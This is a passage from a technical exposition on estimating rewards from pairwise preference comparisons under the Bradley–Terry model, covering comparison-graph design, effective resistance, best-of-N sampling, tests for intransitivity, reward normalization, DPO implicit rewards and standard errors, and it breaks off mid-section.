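Suppose all four rewards are equal and each compared pair has $m$ labels. The estimate from comparing D with A directly has variance $4/m$, and the estimate through B and C has variance $12/m$. The weighted average with the lowest variance weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, so the direct estimate gets three quarters of the weight and the average has variance $3/m$. Maximum likelihood produces this weighting when labels are plentiful.

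Two resistors of 4 and 12 ohms in parallel also have a joint resistance of 3 ohms. The match is exact for any connected comparison graph. If we replace each compared pair by a resistor whose resistance is the variance of its direct estimate, the variance of any estimated difference is the *effective resistance* between the two alternatives. When routes share edges, we can calculate it from the weighted graph Laplacian $L$. With $m_{ij}$ labels on a pair and $\lambda_{ij} = p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ as before, its entries are

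$$L_{ij} = -m_{ij}\lambda_{ij} \quad (i \ne j), \qquad L_{ii} = \sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}\lambda_{ij}.$$

The variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) \approx R_{ij} = (e_i - e_j)^\top L^{+} (e_i - e_j),$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $L^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $L$ on vectors that sum to zero. In electrical terms, $R_{ij}$ is the voltage between $i$ and $j$ when one unit of current enters at $i$ and leaves at $j$.

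The table gives the variances for equal rewards, multiplied by $m$. The last two columns use the same $3m$ labels as the path.

| Pair | Path, $3m$ labels | Cycle, $4m$ labels | Cycle, $3m$ labels | All six pairs, $3m$ labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 12 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C, B and D | 8 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| A and B, B and C, C and D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **6.7** | **3.3** | **4.4** | **4.0** |

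With the total fixed at $3m$ labels, closing the path into a cycle cuts the variance of the estimated reward difference between D and A by two thirds if all four rewards are equal. The gain is smaller with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because D usually beats A and a label on that pair therefore carries little information. The variance for D and A then falls from $15.3/m$ to $12.0/m$, and the average over all pairs falls from $8.5/m$ to $8.2/m$. Spreading the same $3m$ labels over all six pairs lowers the average to $7.7/m$.

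By Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, adding labels to a pair never raises any effective resistance. But moving labels from one pair to another can raise some resistances. In the running example, the effective resistance between A and B is $5.9/m$ for the cycle with $3m$ labels and $5.1/m$ for the path, so the cycle gives a slightly worse estimate of the gap between A and B.

### How the shape of the graph governs the error

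Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived bounds on the error for any connected graph. They assume that judges make $T$ comparisons in total, on pairs chosen in advance. The rewards must sum to zero and lie within a known range, and the link must be known and satisfy a curvature condition, which the logistic and probit links both do. For $n$ alternatives, the expected total squared error of maximum likelihood is then at most of order

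$$\frac{n}{\lambda_2 T},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian with each edge weighted by its share of the labels. Once $T$ is large enough, no method and no graph can achieve a worst-case error below order $n^2/T$. A graph is therefore optimal, apart from a constant factor, if $\lambda_2$ is at least of order $1/n$.

The next table shows results from the variance formula for 100 equally good answers and 10,000 labels, alongside the growth rates that Shah and colleagues derived. The typical standard error is the square root of the average variance over all pairs. A *barbell* has two groups of 50 answers, with every pair compared inside each group and only one pair compared across the groups. An *expander* is a graph that is hard to cut in two even though it has few edges. The one used here is a random graph in which judges compare each answer with four others.

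| Graph | Pairs compared | Labels per pair | Typical standard error | Growth of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 2 | 0.20 | $n^2/T$ |
| Expander | 200 | 50 | 0.24 | $n^2/T$ |
| Star | 99 | 101 | 0.28 | $n^2/T$ |
| Barbell | 2,451 | 4 | 0.74 | at least $n^3/T$ |
| Cycle | 100 | 100 | 0.82 | at least $n^3/T$ |
| Path | 99 | 101 | 1.15 | at least $n^3/T$ |

The number of compared pairs is a poor guide to precision. The barbell has 25 times as many as the star, but its estimates are much less precise, because every reward difference between an item in one group and an item in the other depends on a single pair with about four labels. The formula also understates the barbell's error, since four labels on an evenly matched pair are unanimous one time in eight, and the estimate is then infinite.

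For the path, cycle and barbell, the upper bound is of order $n^4/T$, which leaves a gap between it and the lower bound. The variance formula for a path with equal rewards gives about $2n^3/(3T)$, which agrees with the lower bound. This fits a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that the true error is proportional to the trace of the Laplacian's pseudoinverse, which equals the sum of all effective resistances divided by $n$.

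The graph matters much less if the analyst wants to predict choices only for the pairs that judges compare. Shah and colleagues show that the average squared error, weighted by how often judges compare each pair, is of order $n/T$ for every connected graph. With equal rewards, the average variance, weighted in the same way, is exactly $4(n-1)/T$. Extra pairs thus reduce error mainly for differences that would otherwise depend on long chains of comparisons.

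### A bound for each pair

The total squared error can hide large differences between pairs. Han and colleagues instead bound the error of every estimated difference separately. If $n$ is large, then with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$ all pairs satisfy, up to a constant,

$$\big|(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) - (r_i - r_j)\big| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$, the *spectral gap*, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian weighted by the number of labels on each pair. The result requires the range of the rewards to stay bounded as $n$ grows and the spectral gap to grow faster than $(\log n)^2$. Unlike some earlier results, it does not require each alternative to appear in a similar number of comparisons.

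The term with $R_{ij}$ is the sampling noise from the variance formula, enlarged so that the bound holds for all pairs at once. The spectral-gap term bounds the remaining error, which comes from the curvature of the link, and is the same for all pairs. This second term can be the larger one. Suppose judges compare each of two reference answers $k$ times with each of the other $n-2$ answers. Then $n-2$ parallel routes join the two reference answers, so their effective resistance is of order $1/(nk)$ and shrinks as answers are added, while the spectral-gap term stays at order $(\log n)^2/k$. This makes sense because each route passes through an answer with only $2k$ labels, and averaging many routes reduces their noise but not a bias they share. Han and colleagues use this graph to show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors in some cases.

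If the noise is large enough relative to this remainder, the estimated difference is approximately normal with variance $R_{ij}$, and the analyst can compute an ordinary confidence interval. The condition is that $\lambda_2^2 R_{ij}$ grows faster than $(\log n)^4$. This condition can hold for one pair and fail for another in the same graph.

In a well-connected graph, the effective resistance $R_{ij}$ between alternatives $i$ and $j$ depends mostly on how many comparisons involve each of them. Han and colleagues show that if judges compare each pair at most once and every comparison counts as a one-ohm resistor, then $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons involving $i$. An analyst with such a graph can therefore improve the estimate of a particular reward difference by comparing either alternative with almost any other.

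The analysis also covers designs that include each pair at random, with probabilities that may vary widely between pairs. All errors tend to zero if the smallest probability is well above $(\log n)^2/n$, which is only a factor of $\log n$ above the threshold for a random graph to be connected.

### Margin and connectivity in reward models

A reward model does not give each response its own free reward, so the Laplacian no longer describes its error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of a spectral gap to this case. For a class $\mathcal H$ of candidate reward functions, they define the *connectivity* of the training data as

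$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal H} \frac{\mathbb E_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair, and the variance is taken within each prompt. Connectivity is low if two candidates nearly agree on every compared pair but disagree about the test responses. If each response has its own reward, this quantity is equivalent to the spectral gap. If rewards are linear in known features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

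The researchers measure success by *accuracy*, the share of test pairs that the fitted model puts in the right order. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward difference of a test pair, which they call its *margin*. A fitted model can reverse a pair only if its error exceeds the margin. For any threshold $k$, the model therefore orders a pair correctly if the margin is at least $k$ and the error is smaller than $k$. This gives

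$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant and Comp measures the richness of the candidate class relative to the number of labels. The bound assumes that the choices follow BTL and that the bounded candidate class contains the true reward function.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on synthetic data with 16 items, using a small two-layer neural network to generate true rewards between −1 and 1. To vary the margin, they replaced the rewards with evenly spaced values in the same order. Training on these values gave higher accuracy, mostly when there were few labels and on pairs whose original rewards were close. This does not contradict the advantage of near-ties for measuring distances, because accuracy depends only on order.

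The experiments varied connectivity by changing how often good and bad items appeared as the rejected response. Extreme settings in either direction lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. Choosing the rejected responses to maximize connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

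They then trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset, using fixed internal features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
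| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues read these results as support for the theory, since SHP does better than the two safety datasets despite smaller margins, but the evidence is thin. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, though that difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also benefits from matching the test data. The datasets differ in who labelled them and what those people preferred, which could affect accuracy independently of which pairs they compared.

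### Pairs from best-of-N sampling

Developers often choose pairs by *best-of-N sampling*. A language model generates $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst of the $N$ or a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a BTL fit learns from such pairs and how large $N$ should be. The paper assumes that the judge always identifies the best response.

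In the practical versions, the better response therefore wins every comparison, and an unrestricted fit would push all gaps to infinity. The researchers obtain exact results for a simplified version, in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the same language model. The BTL model then fits exactly, and the learned reward of a response is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

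plus a constant for each prompt, where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the language model generates $y$ and $P_{\text{best of }N}$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ draws. They prove that fits to the practical versions approach this reward, or its counterpart for best against worst, as $N$ grows, provided the candidate reward functions are bounded.

The learned reward preserves the order of the responses but not the differences in reward between them. Suppose a language model generates A, B, C and D equally often. The table shows the learned rewards, with A's reward set to zero.

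| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned with $N = 2$ | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| Learned with $N = 8$ | 0 | 5.54 | 8.75 | 10.98 |

The learned values would be the same if D's true reward were 30, because they depend only on how the true reward ranks the responses, how often the language model generates them, and $N$. An analyst who wants reward differences in the BTL sense should not take them from best-of-N data.

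A larger $N$ involves a trade-off for ranking. Margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, but connectivity falls because the comparisons concentrate on a few pairs. In the example, the share of comparisons between A and B falls from one in 12 with $N = 2$ to one in 768 with $N = 8$. As $N$ grows, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on D. If the rejected response is instead an independent worst-of-$N$ draw, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses. With $N = 8$, 81% of comparisons would be between A and D.

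The loss is much more serious with worst-of-N draws, where a single edge leaves B and C out of the comparisons. A star is still connected, although on four equally likely answers its spectral gap is half that of comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

In simulations, larger $N$ gave higher accuracy when comparisons were few. With about 8,000 comparisons or more, $N = 2$ was at least as good, and with 131,000 it beat $N = 8$ by up to ten percentage points. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with a reward model as the judge, larger $N$ again helped when data were scarce, but smaller $N$ never did better, even with more data. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ matched training on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, although it required twice as many generated responses.

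Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are easy to get. This advice depends on how much work each label takes. A tournament needs $N - 1$ comparisons to find the best of $N$ responses. The paper gives the figure as about $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds. At $N = 16$, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 pairwise judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$. Using $N = 16$ instead of $N = 2$ therefore saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 responses in less than four times the time it takes to compare two.

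Choosing a language model that often generates responses of intermediate quality can also widen margins, because the margin between two responses then grows faster with $N$. On PKU-SafeRLHF, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones reduced it considerably. The proposed explanation is that low-scoring but harmless responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones.

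### Testing the model with cycles

Extra comparisons reduce error when choices follow the model, and they also let the analyst test whether choices do follow it. A tree alone doesn't allow this test, because inverting the link on each edge gives rewards that perfectly fit any $n-1$ choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

An extra edge closes a cycle. Going around the cycle returns to the starting reward, so the log-odds of preferring each alternative to the previous one must sum to zero. For three alternatives, this is Good's requirement that odds multiply along a chain, which can also be written as the *product rule*

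$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$. In words, the two ways of going round in a circle are equally probable. Hamilton and colleagues note that the same condition appears as Kolmogorov's criterion for a reversible Markov chain, and elsewhere as the absence of arbitrage.

Suppose judges prefer B to A and C to B with probability 0.731 each, but also prefer C to A with probability 0.731, where the model requires 0.881. For B over A, C over B and A over C, the left side of the rule is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144, and the right side is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053. The rule fails even though the majority preferences put the three answers in a consistent order. A majority cycle, such as A over C, C over B and B over A, is a more drastic failure. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically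 Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the model rules out such a cycle, because the three reward differences around it must sum to zero and so cannot all be positive.

#### How many restrictions there are

To count the independent restrictions, choose a spanning tree in each connected component and fit the rewards to it. Every remaining edge closes exactly one cycle with the tree, and its log-odds agree with the fitted rewards exactly when the sum around that cycle is zero. The number of restrictions is therefore

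$$\text{edges} - \text{nodes} + \text{components}.$$

For four answers, there are 0 restrictions with a tree, 1 with the cycle and 3 with all six pairs. A thousand prompts, each with all six pairs, have 3,000 restrictions in total.

When judges compare every pair, checking the triangles that include one fixed alternative is enough. There are $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ of these, the same as the number of restrictions. *The Bradley–Terry condition is $L_1$–testable* (2016) proves an approximate version. If the two sides of the product rule differ by a factor of at most $1+\epsilon$ in each of these triangles, then some set of strengths reproduces every choice probability to within the same factor.

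An edge that lies on no cycle is never tested. The barbell has 2,352 restrictions, but none involves the pair that joins its two halves. All differences between the halves depend on that comparison, and it is the only one that the others cannot check. Pairs that judges never compare are also untested, which is why Makur and Singh restrict their test to observed pairs.

#### Separating the consistent part from the cyclic part

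When the log-odds around a cycle do not sum to zero, the analyst can measure how far they are from fitting any set of rewards. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for this, HodgeRank, which uses least squares to find the rewards whose differences are closest to the observed strengths of preference. The method accepts several measures of strength, and the log-odds are the natural one for BTL. Subtracting the fitted differences leaves a *cyclic* part that no rewards can explain.

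Suppose the three comparisons on the path from A to D each have log-odds of 1, but judges prefer D to A with log-odds of 2 instead of the 3 that the path implies (a probability of 0.881 instead of 0.953). The log-odds around the cycle then sum to 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Least squares with equal weights divides this discrepancy evenly among the four edges.

| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
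|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D over C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A over D | −2 | −2.25 | 0.25 |

The fitted rewards are 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. The fitted and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 6.75 and 0.25, add up to the total of 7. The cyclic part is under 4% of the total, and Jiang and colleagues would treat such a small share as a certificate that the ranking is reliable.

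They split the cyclic part further into *curl*, which is inconsistency around triangles, and a *harmonic* part, which appears only around longer cycles. They suggest that if curl dominates, the order of closely ranked alternatives is doubtful but the broad ranking is sound. This interpretation depends on which pairs judges compared. In the table, the whole cyclic part is harmonic because the graph has no triangles. If judges also compared A with C, the cycle would divide into two triangles, and all the inconsistency would count as curl.

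The cyclic part can also show where the model fails. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) defines the intransitivity of a pair as the distance between its true log-odds and those of the BTL model. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) represents the cyclic part as a combination of cycles on three items and looks for a minimal combination, which narrows the failure down to particular groups of items.

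#### Sampling noise

Observed log-odds usually don't sum exactly to zero around a cycle, even if the model is correct. With $m$ labels per pair, the variance of the sum is approximately the sum of $1/(m\lambda_e)$ over the cycle's edges. In the example this is $24.8/m$, so 100 labels per pair give a standard error of 0.50, and the discrepancy of 1 is two standard errors. To detect it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 195 labels per pair, or nearly 800 in all.

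With several cycles, the analyst can fit the rewards by least squares, weighting each pair by $m\lambda_e$, and sum the weighted squared residuals. If the model holds and labels are plentiful, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of restrictions. A HodgeRank residual is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of labels, because it can be large when labels are scarce even if the model holds.

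No such calculation is needed to see that some data contradict the model. Suppose judges compare each adjacent pair in a cycle of $n$ alternatives $k$ times and always prefer the next alternative to the previous one. These data satisfy Ford's condition, and maximum likelihood returns $n$ equal rewards, with no sign in the estimate that anything is wrong. But *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that such data are exponentially improbable under any rewards. Its argument gives a probability of at most $2^{-nk}$ here, which is about one in a million for four answers and five labels per pair.

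For large problems, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies how far choice probabilities must be from every BTL model before a test can reliably detect the difference. It gives upper bounds on this distance for certain graphs and a matching lower bound when judges compare all pairs. Its simulations set the test's threshold by permuting the data instead of using a formula.

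The test can fail because the judges have no consistent scale, or because they have one with a link function other than the logistic, which would predict different probabilities for the pairs outside the tree. A failed test does not distinguish between these causes. After a failure, the meaning of the fitted rewards depends on how the analyst chose the pairs.

### Repeating a few pairs or spreading the labels

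With four answers, spreading the labels costs nothing. Suppose the analyst can afford 600 labels in the running example.

| Design | Labels per pair | Typical standard error | Restrictions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted path | 200 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Cycle | 150 | 0.20 | 1 |
| All six pairs | 100 | 0.20 | 3 |

Even the best tree is no more precise than the other two designs, and it requires the analyst to know the order of the answers beforehand.

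Spreading labels over more pairs also reduces the error caused by small departures from the model. Suppose each pair's log-odds deviate from the reward difference by an independent random amount with standard deviation 0.3, perhaps because judges notice different things in different pairs. On the path, the estimated difference between D and A has an error of about 0.52, however many labels there are. With all six pairs weighted equally, the deviations partly cancel and the error is about 0.21.

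Repetition has the advantage when the analyst wants to know which pair violates the model. Take the earlier case of 100 equally good answers and 10,000 labels. If one pair's log-odds are off by 1, its residual is about 2.5 standard errors in the expander, where each pair has 50 labels, and only 0.7 when the labels cover all pairs. In exchange, the typical standard error of a reward difference is 0.24 instead of 0.20. (With 200 pairs to check, one residual of 2.5 standard errors would not be remarkable by itself, but it would tell the analyst where to collect more labels.)

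For small budgets, Shah and colleagues also prefer an expander with few edges per alternative. Labelling every pair of 100 answers once takes 4,950 labels, compared with 200 for every edge of the expander. The expander still has 101 restrictions, so the analyst can start with it and add labels to the pairs that fit the model worst.

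## Choosing the zero point of the reward

Judges' choices can't determine the level of the rewards in a stratum, no matter how many pairs they compare, so the analyst has to set it by a convention called a *normalization*. The normalization leaves every reward difference unchanged, but it affects the standard errors that software reports, how a penalty changes the estimates, and the noise when developers train a language model on the rewards.

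### Four normalizations

To normalize a stratum, the analyst subtracts one number $c$ from all its rewards. Some rules for choosing $c$ involve a *policy*, the probabilities with which an agent picks each action. The main rules are:

- reference action at zero: $c = r_{\text{ref}}$, the reward of one chosen action
- rewards summing to zero: $c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$
- mean zero under a policy $\pi$: $c = \sum_i \pi(i)\, r_i$
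- log-partition zero: $c = \beta \log \sum_i \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{r_i/\beta}$

In the last rule, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually the language model before preference training, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty for moving away from that policy, not the judges' temperature. Suppose the model answers the prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30%, and C and D 10% each, and let $\beta = 1$.

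| Normalization | $c$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B at zero | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum zero | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean zero under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Log-partition zero | 1.40 | −1.40 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Converting between normalizations doesn't require the original rewards. If every reward rises by $t$, each rule's $c$ also rises by $t$, so the analyst can apply the new rule directly to rewards normalized by another rule. For example, the sum-zero rewards have a mean of −0.7 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracting −0.7 from them gives the mean-zero row.

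Setting a reference action's reward to zero is the same as setting the mean reward to zero under a policy that always picks that action. Making the rewards sum to zero is the same as setting their mean to zero under a policy that picks all actions equally often. The log-partition rule weights high rewards more heavily. Its $c$ approaches the mean reward under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (0.8 here) as $\beta$ grows, and the highest reward (3 here) as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

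Liu, Fang and Lu (2021), in *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems*, treat all lists of rewards that differ by a constant as one equivalence class. A normalization picks one member of that class. If the normalization is a linear constraint, its weights must not sum to zero. For example, $r_D - r_A = 0$ would force A and D to tie and still allow any constant to be added to all the rewards.

Older statistical papers often make the strengths $e^{r_i}$ sum to one rather than making the rewards sum to zero. In the example, this constraint gives rewards of −3.44, −2.44, −1.44 and −0.44. Anyone comparing published numbers should check which sum each analyst fixed.

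### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

In RLHF, developers look for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\sum_i \pi(i)\, r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i \pi(i) \log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}.$$

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy has a known form,

$$\pi^*(i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\, e^{r_j/\beta},$$

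where $Z$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.123, 0.201, 0.182 and 0.494. Solving for the reward gives

$$r_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)} + \beta \log Z.$$

A language model cannot sum over all possible responses, so $Z$ is expensive to compute. However, $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt and therefore cancels from reward differences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train a language model on choices directly, without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, puts the log-ratio in place of the reward in the BTL loss:

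$$\mathcal L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The *implicit reward* of a response is $\hat r_i = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(i))$. It satisfies the log-partition rule automatically, since

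$$\sum_i \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{\hat r_i/\beta} = \sum_i \pi_\theta(i) = 1,$$

and the logarithm of 1 is zero. For A, the ratio 0.123/0.5 has logarithm −1.40, as in the table. The rule holds at every step of training because probabilities always sum to one. The differences between implicit rewards, on the other hand, match the true ones only if training succeeds.

The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class of rewards contains a member of this form, so using the log-ratio does not limit which preferences DPO can represent. Each class has only one such member, because adding a constant to it would make the sum differ from 1.

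This zero point can mislead someone who reads implicit rewards as quality scores. A response has a positive implicit reward exactly when training has made it more probable. In the example, the implicit reward averages −0.60 under the old policy and +0.65 under the new one. The signs would be the same for any change of policy, good or bad, because the first average is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, the second is $\beta$ times a KL divergence, and KL divergences are never negative.

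### What every normalization leaves alone

The best action stays the same because subtracting $c$ from every reward preserves their order. Regret does too. If the best action is $b$ and a policy $\pi$ picks actions at random, its regret is

$$(r_b - c) - \sum_i \pi(i)(r_i - c) = r_b - \sum_i \pi(i)\, r_i,$$

since the probabilities sum to one. The untrained model in the example has a regret of $3 - 0.8 = 2.2$ in every row of the table.

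The policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{r_i/\beta}$ is also unchanged:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{(r_i - c)/\beta}}{\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\, e^{(r_j - c)/\beta}} = \frac{e^{-c/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{e^{-c/\beta}\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(j)\, e^{r_j/\beta}} = \pi^*(i).$$

Subtracting $c$ from the reward lowers the RLHF objective by exactly $c$ for every policy. The best policy that a neural network can represent therefore stays the best, even if the network can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly.

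Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change the policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that, for the two training objectives it studies, adding a constant to the rewards at each prompt does not change the optimal policy, but rescaling them changes the balance between reward and drift unless $\beta$ changes too. In the example, doubling all four rewards raises the probability of D from 0.49 to 0.83.

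These results cover a single choice within one stratum. The constants matter again when an analyst compares normalized rewards across prompts, or when an action also determines the next state.

### Standard errors

The standard error of a single reward is defined only after the analyst fixes the zero point. Liu and colleagues point out that the information matrix is singular without such a constraint, so it can't be inverted to get standard errors in the usual way.

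Suppose the four answers are equally good and judges compare them along the path from A through B and C to D. Let $v$ be the variance of the estimated difference on each edge. If A's reward is set to zero, the estimates for B, C and D contain the errors of one, two and three edges, respectively. If B's reward is set to zero, the estimates for A and C each contain the error of one edge, and the estimate for D contains the errors of two. Now suppose the rewards are set to sum to zero, and let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the errors on A–B, B–C and C–D. The error in A's reward is then $-(3e_1 + 2e_2 + e_3)/4$, with variance $(9 + 4 + 1)v/16 = 0.875v$, and the error in B's reward is $(e_1 - 2e_2 - e_3)/4$, with variance $0.375v$. By symmetry, the variance is $0.375v$ for C and $0.875v$ for D.

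| Zero point | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at zero | 0 | $v$ | $2v$ | $3v$ | $6v$ |
| B at zero | $v$ | 0 | $v$ | $2v$ | $4v$ |
| Sum zero | $0.875v$ | $0.375v$ | $0.375v$ | $0.875v$ | $2.5v$ |

The variance of the difference between D and A is $3v$ in every row. For example, when the rewards sum to zero, the errors in the two rewards each have variance $0.875v$ and their covariance is $-0.625v$, so the variance of the difference is $0.875v + 0.875v + 2 \times 0.625v = 3v$.

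In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink prove that sum zero gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, whatever the comparison graph. Their argument starts from the sum-zero estimates $\hat r_i$. Any other linear constraint subtracts a weighted average $s$ of these from each of them. The total variance becomes

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i) - 2\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i,\, s\Big) + n\operatorname{Var}(s).$$

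The middle term vanishes because the $\hat r_i$ always sum to zero, so the other constraint adds $n\operatorname{Var}(s)$. With A at zero, $s$ is A's own sum-zero estimate, and the extra is $4 \times 0.875v = 3.5v$, which accounts for the total of $6v$. (The formula displayed in the published proof lacks the factor $n$, but the theorem is unaffected.)

One example is a survey from March 2020, in which members of a university statistics department voted on their favourite online activities during the pandemic. There were 52 respondents, 21 activities and 750 comparisons. The R package BradleyTerry2 set the reward of the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", to zero, although only eight of the comparisons involved it. Every other activity then had a very wide confidence interval. When the rewards were instead constrained to sum to zero, only "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval, and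 most of the others were fairly narrow. If all the activities were about equally popular, intervals for the others would be roughly three times as wide with "Virtual Meeting" at zero as with the sum at zero.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using rewards that sum to zero in practice. This suits a chart with one interval per item, but it doesn't make any comparison between two items more precise. Readers also can't get the variance of a difference by adding two variances from the table. For C minus B, adding them gives $3v$ when A is set to zero and $0.75v$ when the rewards sum to zero, but the correct value is $v$. Software should report standard errors for differences, or the full covariance matrix.

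Another disadvantage of sum zero is that each reward depends on which alternatives are in the stratum. If someone adds a fifth answer with a reward of −5, the mean falls from 1.5 to 0.2 and D's normalized reward rises from 1.5 to 2.8, although D has not changed. With A at zero, D stays at 3. An analyst who tracks responses over time may prefer a reference action for this reason.

### What makes a good reference action

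A reference action should occur in every stratum, or some strata will have no zero point. A refusal is possible for any prompt, and the developer can also generate and store a response to any prompt from a fixed baseline model. Every prompt also has an answer in position A of a data file, but that position does not give the answer the same meaning across prompts.

The reference should also be well connected, as the survey shows. A reference with few comparisons adds the same large term to the variance of every other reward in the stratum.

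The reference response should have a reward close to those of the other responses. If the reference is a refusal and judges compare it with a helpful answer whose reward is five units higher, the variance of the estimated gap is about $150/m$ with $m$ labels, compared with $4/m$ for two equally good answers. With 100 labels, there is also a 51% chance that nobody picks the refusal, in which case the estimate is not finite without a correction such as adding half a count.

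Finally, the reference needs a stable meaning. A refusal is the same kind of act at every prompt, although its quality depends heavily on the request. A baseline response is whatever a particular model wrote, so its meaning changes if the developer replaces that model.

These criteria can conflict. A refusal has a clear meaning, but its reward is often far below that of the other responses to a harmless question. A baseline response is usually closer in reward, but it may be excellent for one prompt and wrong for another. If precision matters most, the analyst can link the refusal to the good answers through comparisons with one or two responses of intermediate quality.

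#### A reference action is not a star centre

The reference action is the one whose reward is set to zero, and an analyst can choose it independently of which pairs judges compare. For example, the analyst can set A's reward to zero after judges have compared the answers along a path, or set B's reward to zero after they have compared every other answer with A, in a star centred on A. The P2R interface of Wang, Liu and Jin uses one trajectory as both the reference and the centre of the star, which makes the two choices easy to confuse.

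With equal rewards, the total variances are:

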